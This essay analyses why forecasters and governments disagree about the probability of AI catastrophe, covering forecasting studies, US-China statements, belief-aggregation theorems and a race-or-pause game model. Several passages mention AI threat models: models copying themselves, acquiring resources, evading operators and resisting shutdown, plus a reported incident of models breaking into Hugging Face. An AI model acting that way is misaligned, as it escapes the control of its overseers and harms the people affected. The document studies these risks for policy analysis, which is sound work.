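The conversations account for little of the narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

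The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Government A's 30% and Government B's 5% differ in odds by a factor of only about eight, so the two governments are much closer together than the two groups were.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the arguments each side gave for itself. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

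Opponents in other fields don't always change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a new experiment together, but forecasters can't test predictions about the year 2100 that way.

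### What might have brought them together

The organizers wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates of catastrophe as much as possible. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on a few dozen of them.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake, who were the median pair on this question:

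| | Chance of "yes" | Estimate now | Estimate if "yes" | Estimate if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yael (concerned)** | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| **Blake (sceptic)** | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30, and a "no" would narrow it to 19. The researchers combined the two forecasts into a single 22% chance of "yes", which implies that the gap should shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

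Even this small convergence depends on combining the forecasts. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as now, because Yael can't expect to move up or down on average and Blake will hardly move at all. Only Blake expects the gap to shrink, because Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does.

The sceptics expected only small changes partly because their estimates were so low. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance that they'll later put it at 1% or higher. The median sceptic said a "yes" from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Many of the sceptics were therefore open to evidence but didn't expect to see it.

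Other questions would have pushed people apart. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of catastrophe had halved. If they did, Riley, a concerned participant, would have dropped from 30% to 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. Claire, a sceptic, would not have moved, nor would most other sceptics. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

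The participants disagreed most openly about what an economic boom would mean. Ten of the 22 said they would become more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said they would become less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI this useful would also be dangerous. Members of both groups also disagreed among themselves.

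### Priors, readings or mistakes?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from different long-term expectations and broader views of how the world works. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically important mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low human well-being, the median probability was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics.

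The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. These starting points are close to the comparison classes that Governments B and A, respectively, used earlier. Each group also thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive.

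The authors say that the groups "started with different priors" and got little new evidence from talking. That is plausible. Private information is a weaker explanation here than it would be for governments, because the participants explained their reasoning for two months and had no obvious motive to hide any of it. They also were not arguing mainly about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that the disputes were mostly about causes and predictions, not morals.

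However, Aumann's theorem also requires each side to trust the other's reasoning, and these groups didn't. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the one each group found most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The lack of trust could have kept the groups from agreeing even if they had a common prior, so the study can't isolate the effect of different priors.

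The forecasts also showed signs of ordinary error. The researchers asked participants how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI systems killed many people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a slightly different version, it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the deaths did not happen. The likelihood ratio they assigned to this evidence was therefore not settled. The same participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI.

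Temperament may matter too. Using data from the 2022 tournament, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the people most worried about AI were also more pessimistic about a largely unrelated danger. It suggests that the experts may be too pessimistic, since pessimists are more likely to study catastrophes and rarely get feedback on their forecasts. But general pessimism can't fully explain the disagreement, because experts and superforecasters differed much more about AI than about other causes of extinction.

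Several readers of the institute's summary debated whether the concerned group was biased. One said that relying on long theoretical arguments is special pleading if people do it only for AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because the historical evidence supports the other side. The second reader seems right about why the arguments are theoretical, but this doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

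The study had only 22 participants, and the organizers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such persistent gaps are. It also concerns individuals, not governments. The participants hardly converged even though they had no state secrets or divided agencies to contend with, which suggests that greater openness between governments might not be enough to bring their estimates together.

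### Newcomers at a public talk

Arguments may have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event before and after an hour of talk, debate and questions. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin moderated and presented the counterarguments.

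Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment and six lowered them. The mean estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

The newcomers and the experts started with similar estimates, but the newcomers then moved away from the experts. If the newcomers had only been catching up on information the experts already had, their estimates should have stayed close to the experts'. Perhaps the experts knew better replies to the speaker, or the newcomers felt some pressure to agree with him.

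The survey can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The results show that one event can shift newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening, but they provide little evidence about whether informed people have different priors.

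### Why a tie on accuracy settles nothing

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so their records give outsiders little reason to trust one group's estimate of catastrophe over the other's.

Experts did better than superforecasters on four tests of AI progress, having given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for superforecasters. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Experts did worse on some climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32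 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Multiplying the probabilities for the four AI tests makes the experts' forecasts look about 65 times as good as the superforecasters'. That would be right if the tests were independent, but all four depended on how quickly AI was improving, so they are closer to a single test. On each test alone, the experts' forecasts were two to four times as good. This is a reason to prefer the experts' views on the pace of AI, but not a decisive one.

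A forecasting record has much less bearing on catastrophe, because it can favour one side only if the two sides' beliefs about catastrophe led them to expect different results in the short run. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks. In the 2023 collaboration, expectations about AI's near future were only loosely connected to estimates of catastrophe. The median sceptic would put existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI were solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% otherwise. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if AI could do this, putting the risk at 20% instead of about 24%.

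The institute also found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy and their views about long-run risks. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Such a rule will correctly predict no catastrophe every year until one happens, so even a long run of good scores couldn't show that it was safe to rely on.

### The estimates of 2026

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, which asks for numerical forecasts about AI's abilities and effects. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute reports these median estimates from experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

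| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If AI progress is slow** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **If AI progress is rapid** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures come only from experts, so they can't show whether superforecasters have come to agree about a disaster on this scale. All three groups estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. So superforecasters are not generally complacent about AI.

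The panel also shows who has changed their minds as AI has advanced. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute describes how it repeated a question after nine months, asking how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast changed as follows:

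| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| **Superforecasters** | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| **Public** | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public barely moved and is now further from the experts. The superforecasters' shift counts against the idea that they ignore evidence. But the scale measures how much AI will matter, for better or worse, so people can agree that it will matter as much as electricity and still disagree about catastrophe.

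Small changes in wording make all these numbers hard to compare. In a survey reported in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, far above the panel's 1% or less. But in that survey a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' median was about ten times as high, at 1%, when the researchers asked about AI killing 60% of humanity instead of causing an existential catastrophe. Two governments could also seem to disagree about AI catastrophe when they only mean different things by it.

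Some of the real disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, and events should gradually settle that. The panel experts' odds of catastrophe by 2100 are about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration ended with odds that differed by a factor of about 210. The questions and the people were different, so the comparison is rough, but agreement about the speed of progress would probably have left most of that gap.

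## What do the United States and China say about losing control of AI?

Both governments say humans should keep control of AI, but neither appears to have published an estimate of the chance that humans will lose it. Chinese government bodies have written about the danger more directly than American ones. Senior American officials have more often said the main risk is China getting ahead.

### Chinese frameworks and plans

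China's most detailed official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), the government drafted it with research organizations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, use the framework to gauge what China's technical experts and policy advisers think. They find growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

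The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, already mentioned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Grading risks is more precise than giving a general warning, but it doesn't assign them probabilities.

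The framework comes from a standards committee, so it is only indirect evidence of what China's leaders believe. But President Xi Jinping made the same point when he met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. He called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

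Several Chinese bodies share responsibility for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps its influence by updating the safety framework every year, while a new international organization was expected to represent China abroad. Other parts of the government promote AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A cabinet that approves both the framework and the plan may be balancing two goals, or its members may disagree about how dangerous AI is.

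### American statements

The Trump administration's main policy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. It acknowledges that people have a poor understanding of how advanced AI works internally, and it recommends research on controlling these systems. But the national security risks it singles out for testing are mainly misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

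Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has emphasized different risks on different occasions. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In a November speech he talked about shared risks and keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

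None of this shows how likely officials think a catastrophe is. Suppose an official thinks China has a 40% chance of winning the race, which would mean a loss of 50 units for the United States, and that a catastrophe has a 15% chance and would mean a loss of 100. The expected losses are 20 and 15, so the official would call China the biggest risk, as would an official who made the same estimates but put the chance of catastrophe at 1%.

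Trump's statements are also hard to interpret. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that on the morning of Xi's White House visit in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi stood next to him and said that AI development must always be under human control. Either Trump was wrong about what China believed, or he found it useful to claim China's support. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), reports that Trump told Xi that day that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it.

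In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Someone could hold this view of regulation while thinking a catastrophe quite likely.

Other Americans openly disagree with the president. The day before Xi's visit to the White House, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

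### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024 the two countries declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that they then held no official AI talks for two years, agreed in May 2026 to restart them, and faced a series of delays. American officials had wanted a dedicated round of talks and a working group of technical experts. Instead, the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

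After the September summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither government mentions loss of control in the quoted passages.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement.

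"Human control" has at least two meanings in these texts. A rule that a person must approve every missile launch keeps humans in control of that decision, but it doesn't stop an AI system from evading its operators and resisting being switched off, which could lead to catastrophe. A government could accept the rule because it worries about accidental war and still think an AI system escaping human control is science fiction. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that the two governments estimate the chance of AI catastrophe similarly.

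### The evidence they share

Both governments can read the published research, the American incident reports of 2026, and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio. Experts nominated by both countries advised on the report's first edition, published in January 2025. China backed the second, in February 2026, but Time magazine reported that the United States declined to. The first edition gives no agreed probability for loss of control. It records that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

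Scientists from the two countries also meet without their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such meetings may help the researchers interpret evidence the same way, but neither government has to adopt their interpretation.

People can also use the same incident to argue for different policies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it. According to Roytburg, its chief executive told the Security Council that the company then fought the attack with an open-source model from China. A supporter of open models could cite this as proof that they improve safety. Someone worried about the abuse of open models, as the drafters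 of the Chinese framework are, could reply that an attacker might download the same model.

Each country also tends to see the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If Chinese officials blame an American incident on careless American companies, they will learn little from it about their own systems, and American officials could dismiss a Chinese incident in the same way. Both sides would then have seen the evidence without raising their estimates of the danger from their own AI.

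The new incident channel could add to the shared evidence, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That might do more than the alerts to bring their estimates together, because the two sides could agree on what happened in an incident and still disagree about what it means.

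In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called for something broader, a "Manchester Compact" between nations that would include disclosure of AI risks and incidents. The compact would be more useful if it also covered near misses and failed tests, which are much more common than serious incidents.

Both governments would probably still withhold their classified tests, their intelligence about each other's laboratories and the weaknesses of their military systems. Talks can even give a government reasons to say less. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the AI dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read that recommendation too.

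### Can a government have a prior?

So far the model has assigned Governments A and B one probability each, as if each were a person. People within real governments both disagree about the danger and want different things, and two theorems show that this is a serious problem for the model.

Suppose a government is considering a law that would let officials shut down any AI system after a serious incident. The security ministry thinks AI is probably safe but takes the danger seriously. It values the law because it could prevent a disaster, though it would cause pointless delays if AI is safe. The technology ministry expects officials hardly ever to use the law and thinks it would reassure customers. If AI is dangerous, however, the shutdowns would ruin the industry that the ministry exists to promote. The numbers are invented:

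| | Probability that AI is dangerous | Value of the law if dangerous | Value if safe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security ministry** | 30% | 10 | −4 | 0.2 |
| **Technology ministry** | 5% | −12 | 1 | 0.35 |
| **Sum of both** | | −2 | −3 | |

Both ministries want the law, but it produces a loss when their values are added together, whether AI is dangerous or safe. A government that acted on those combined values would therefore reject the law, whatever single probability it gave to AI being dangerous.

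Giving one ministry more weight than the other would rescue this law, but it wouldn't solve the general problem. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979), shows that any method of combining members' probabilities separately from their utilities will sometimes override a unanimous preference, unless one member's probabilities always become the group's. Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, let groups combine the two in any way and found that if members differ enough in both probabilities and utilities, a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and respects unanimous preferences must adopt a single member's preferences.

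The reason is visible in the example. To respect every unanimous preference, the government must value each policy at a weighted sum of the two ministries' expected values. With equal weights, that sum is

0.30 × (security's value if dangerous) + 0.05 × (technology's value if dangerous) + 0.70 × (security's value if safe) + 0.95 × (technology's value if safe).

The security ministry's wishes count six times as much as the technology ministry's if AI is dangerous, but only about three quarters as much if it is safe. The government therefore has no single set of values to combine with a probability. This problem would disappear if the ministries agreed on the probability that AI is dangerous, because the ratio would then be the same in both cases. It would also disappear if they had the same values, because the government could then use the average of their probabilities, 17.5%.

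One response is that the government shouldn't always follow a unanimous preference. The ministries agree about the law only because they disagree about the danger, and their estimates can't both be right. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) require a group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members also agree on the relevant probabilities. A group can then average both its members' probabilities and their values. This seems a sensible rule for a committee that wants to be consistent, but it is less convincing as a description of a cabinet, because two ministers who both want a law will usually pass it even if they disagree about the danger.

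A government run by one dominant leader comes closer to having a prior, because the leader's own estimate can serve as the government's. But that estimate can change when the leader does. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the change of president could explain this without any new test result.

Suppose a leader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30% loses an election to one who puts it at 5%. The government's estimate has fallen as if it had received strongly reassuring evidence, but nobody has learned anything new about the risk. A rival who sees only the change in policy might wrongly conclude that the government has secret tests showing AI to be safe, and relax its own precautions. Xi has led China since 2012, so a sudden change in China's position would be more likely to come from a shift in influence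 among agencies or advisers than from a change of leader.

### Is one number enough?

A single probability may not capture even one leader's uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability represents this kind of uncertainty poorly because it mixes randomness with ignorance.

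Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star while two are blank. At least one side of the die has a star, then, and at most four do, though you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since a third of the sides you've seen have one. Lohn calls the minimum, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the maximum, 4/6, its Plausibility. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance.

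For AI, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is

C / (C + N).

Governments A and B could then have estimates of 30% and 5% for the following reasons:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government A** | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 30% | 93% |
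| **Government B** | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 5% | 43% |

These governments agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Another warning about AI misbehaviour wouldn't address this disagreement, but B might reduce it by showing A why it trusts its safeguards. Lohn shows that the same could be true of the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 collaboration.

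The method's results can vary widely. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they have no view on the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign those remainders to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. The second rule also gives a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

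A follower of Savage would also object that a government whose choices are consistent acts on some probability, whether or not it can state one. This objection gives game theorists a good reason to keep using probabilities, but it describes governments less well, since the ministries in the example had no consistent probability to act on. It also doesn't undermine Lohn's practical advice that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

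### What behaviour can reveal

"A believes 30%, B believes 5%" is a fair description of two leaders who each control their government's decision at a particular moment, but a much less accurate one of two states over many years. Neither government publishes such numbers, so an analyst who wants to use them has to infer them from what the governments do.

A costly action can set a minimum. Suppose a one-year pause would cost a government 2 units and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost it 50. If it has no other reason to pause, it will do so only if

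p × 1/2 × 50 > 2,

so a pause would show that it puts the chance of catastrophe above 8%. The calculation depends on knowing how large a loss the government expects, which an outsider usually doesn't. Failing to pause shows less, because an alarmed government may keep building if it thinks its rival will.

Actions that require little sacrifice reveal very little about how likely a government thinks catastrophe is. An incident channel requires almost none, so a government would want one even if it put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Rules that delay its own military projects would be better evidence, as would moving money from making AI more capable to keeping it under control. Spending on control is still ambiguous, though, because a government might also fund it to make its systems more reliable and therefore more useful.

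Changes in behaviour after an incident may be the most informative evidence of what a government believes. Its values probably don't change much in a month, so if the same leaders tighten the rules soon after a serious failure, they have probably raised their estimate of the risk. If a rival government sees the same failure and does nothing, the two may be interpreting the evidence differently. The rival could also be waiting for a better moment, or hoping to gain from the other's caution.

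The public record doesn't show which country is more like Government A. China has the more explicit documents about loss of control, but it is pushing for very rapid adoption of AI. The American president rejects new guardrails, but his Treasury secretary proposed the incident channel.

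## How is a game solved when the players' priors differ?

A game theorist can work out what two governments with given estimates would do, even without knowing which country is more like Government A. The example game below uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the published models of AI races.

### The example game

Governments A and B each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards more powerful AI or to pause. If only one races, it gains 20 points and its rival loses 20. If both race or both pause, each gets zero. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which takes a further 100 points from each government. The probability of a catastrophe is p if one government races, 1.5p if both do, and zero if neither does. A government that races alone therefore ends up with −80 points if there is a catastrophe.

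The governments may disagree about p, and each works out its expected payoff from its own estimate:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −20 − 100p |
| **Race** | 20 − 100p | −150p |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 20 − 100p > 0, which means p < 0.2. If the rival races, racing is better when −150p > −20 − 100p, which means p < 0.4. So a government whose estimate is below 20% races whatever its rival does, and one whose estimate is above 40% pauses whatever its rival does. (This holds for estimates up to two thirds, since 1.5p can't exceed one.)

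Between 20% and 40%, each government wants to do what the other does. At 30%, racing against a rival that pauses brings 20 points and an expected loss of 30. If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only 15 points of expected loss and avoids falling behind, which would cost 20. A government that is unsure what its rival will do, and gives a probability of x to its racing, should race if

20 − 100p + 50px > 0, or x > 2 − 0.4/p.

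A government with a prior of 30% therefore races if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will race, and a government with a prior of 25% races if it is more than 40% sure.

### Three pairs of estimates

Suppose the two estimates are common knowledge and neither government has secret information. If the estimates differ, Aumann's theorem implies that the priors differ too.

Suppose A's estimate is 30% and B's is 5%. B races whatever A does. A can see this and races too, because it expects to lose 45 points by racing and 50 by pausing. A then puts the chance of catastrophe at 45%, and B puts it at 7.5%. Both would be better off if both paused, but B would then expect to gain 15 points by racing alone.

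If A's estimate is 50% and B's is still 5%, A pauses and B races. A expects to lose 70 points by pausing, compared with 75 by racing. A's higher estimate has changed its own behaviour but not B's, and A still sees a 50% chance of catastrophe.

When A's prior is 30% and B's is 25%, each government wants to match the other's action. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, A expects to lose 45 points and B 37.5. In either case, neither would want to change its action alone, so the game has two solutions. Choosing between them is a separate problem.

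The same reasoning covers every other pair of estimates:

| | B below 20% | B at 20–40% | B above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A below 20%** | Both race | Both race | Only A races |
| **A at 20–40%** | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| **A above 40%** | Only B races | Both pause | Both pause |

The outcome is uncertain only when both estimates are in the middle range. A large disagreement can therefore make the game easier to predict, if each government knows roughly what the other's estimate is.

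### What a common prior adds

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own action. At 30% and 25%, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to race, and another for both to pause. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* shows that equilibria can exist without a common prior, but it is less clear why anybody would play one. Aumann noted that each player would do its part only if it expected the other to do the same, and that many people will find this circular.

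Aumann's alternative is correlated equilibrium, in which a random signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, describes a game in which two players who randomize separately get 2.5 points each on average. If they agree to let a coin toss choose between the game's two other equilibria, they average 3 each. The coin toss isn't binding, but neither player has a reason to ignore it. A mediator who tells each player only their own recommended action can raise the average to 3.33.

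Players can be in a correlated equilibrium without a coin or a mediator. Aumann treats each player's action as part of the state of the world, so a player can be uncertain about a rival's action just as it can about any other fact. He proved in 1987 that the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior over these states and it is common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff given its information. Each player's "signal" is then whatever information led to its decision.

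Governments that disagree about the chance of catastrophe could still have a common prior about what each of them will do, once each government's estimate is built into its payoffs. Aumann's theorem would then apply to that prior. With catastrophe estimates of 30% and 25%, A must think B at least 67% likely to race whenever A races, and at most 67% likely whenever A pauses. For B, the threshold is 40%. Under a common prior, these conditions limit the chance that exactly one government races to 8/15, or 53%.

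Without a common prior about actions, this limit disappears. Even if both governments reason well from their own beliefs, A might race because it is sure that B will race, while B pauses because it is sure that A will pause. B expected to get 0, but once it sees A racing alone, it expects to lose 45 points.

Aumann's game in which each player expects to win 3 points from the other is a more extreme case. In any two-player game where no action is weakly dominated (never better than some other action and sometimes worse), players with different priors can each expect almost the highest payoff the game offers. Aumann thought this hid the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to study.

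Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990) also defends correlated equilibrium, but with a weaker common prior assumption. It starts from the principle that rational people shouldn't leave anyone an opportunity for riskless profit. This principle is reasonable for traders but has less force for governments, which rarely bet.

### What remains without one

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, start by assuming only that the players' rationality is common knowledge. The actions consistent with this assumption are the rationalizable ones. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the rival will do, where every rival action the belief treats as possible is itself a best reply to some belief, and so on.

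We find these actions by deleting every action that is worse than another one whatever the rival does, then repeating this with the actions that are left. If A's prior is 50% and B's is 5%, one round leaves A with pausing and B with racing. At 30% and 5%, the first round deletes pausing for B, and the second deletes pausing for A. At 30% and 25%, no action can be deleted, so all four outcomes are possible, including the one where A races alone by mistake.

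Brandenburger and Dekel prove that players can get exactly the same payoffs from rationalizable actions as in an a posteriori equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, players may have different priors, but each must act sensibly after any information, even information it had considered impossible.

The last condition matters at 30% and 5%. Suppose B plans to pause if it receives a particular report. A is certain that B will receive the report, and B is certain that no such report exists. Pausing would be a mistake for B, but B expects no loss from the plan because it thinks it will never have to carry it out. Without the condition, A could pause in equilibrium because it expects B to make this mistake. The condition requires A to expect B to race instead.

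The predictions for 30% and 5% and for 50% and 5% therefore don't depend on a common prior. At 50%, A doesn't need to know anything about B, but at 30% it will race only if it is more than 67% sure that B will. If A's estimate were 39%, it would have to be more than 97% sure, so even a small doubt about B's estimate could lead it to pause.

Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, accept that equilibrium analysis has weak foundations when priors differ. They therefore study investment games in which repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves each investor with a single action, so their results don't depend on investors knowing each other's strategies.

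### Can governments learn to play an equilibrium?

Players sometimes reach an equilibrium through experience instead of reasoning. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, argue that such learning gives little support to equilibria with different priors. Players have to observe a good deal to learn how their rivals behave, and those observations tend to correct the probabilities they disagree about as well.

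One of their examples can be adapted to AI. Every month a developer tests a new model, releases it if it passes, and withholds it if it fails. Half the models pass, but Government A believes that 90% do and Government B believes that 10% do. Each government can choose a safe policy worth 0.75 points or a gamble. A's gamble yields 1 point if the developer releases the model, and B's yields 1 point if the developer withholds it. Both governments understand the developer's rule, so each expects 0.9 points from its gamble and takes it. This is a Nash equilibrium with different priors. But after watching the developer for a few years, both would notice that it releases only half its models. Each would then expect 0.5 points from its gamble and switch to the safe policy.

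If the governments couldn't see what the developer did, they could go on disagreeing. They also couldn't learn its strategy, so experience would rule out very little of what the governments might do.

An equilibrium with different priors can persist as the players gain experience when each has an action that is best whatever the rival does. In another example from Dekel and colleagues, two players are certain of opposite facts, and each has such an action. When they take these actions, each gets a payoff of 0 whichever of them is right, so neither sees evidence against its own view. Similarly, if A and B both pause in the example game, neither finds out how dangerous racing would have been, and their estimates can stay at 30% and 25%.

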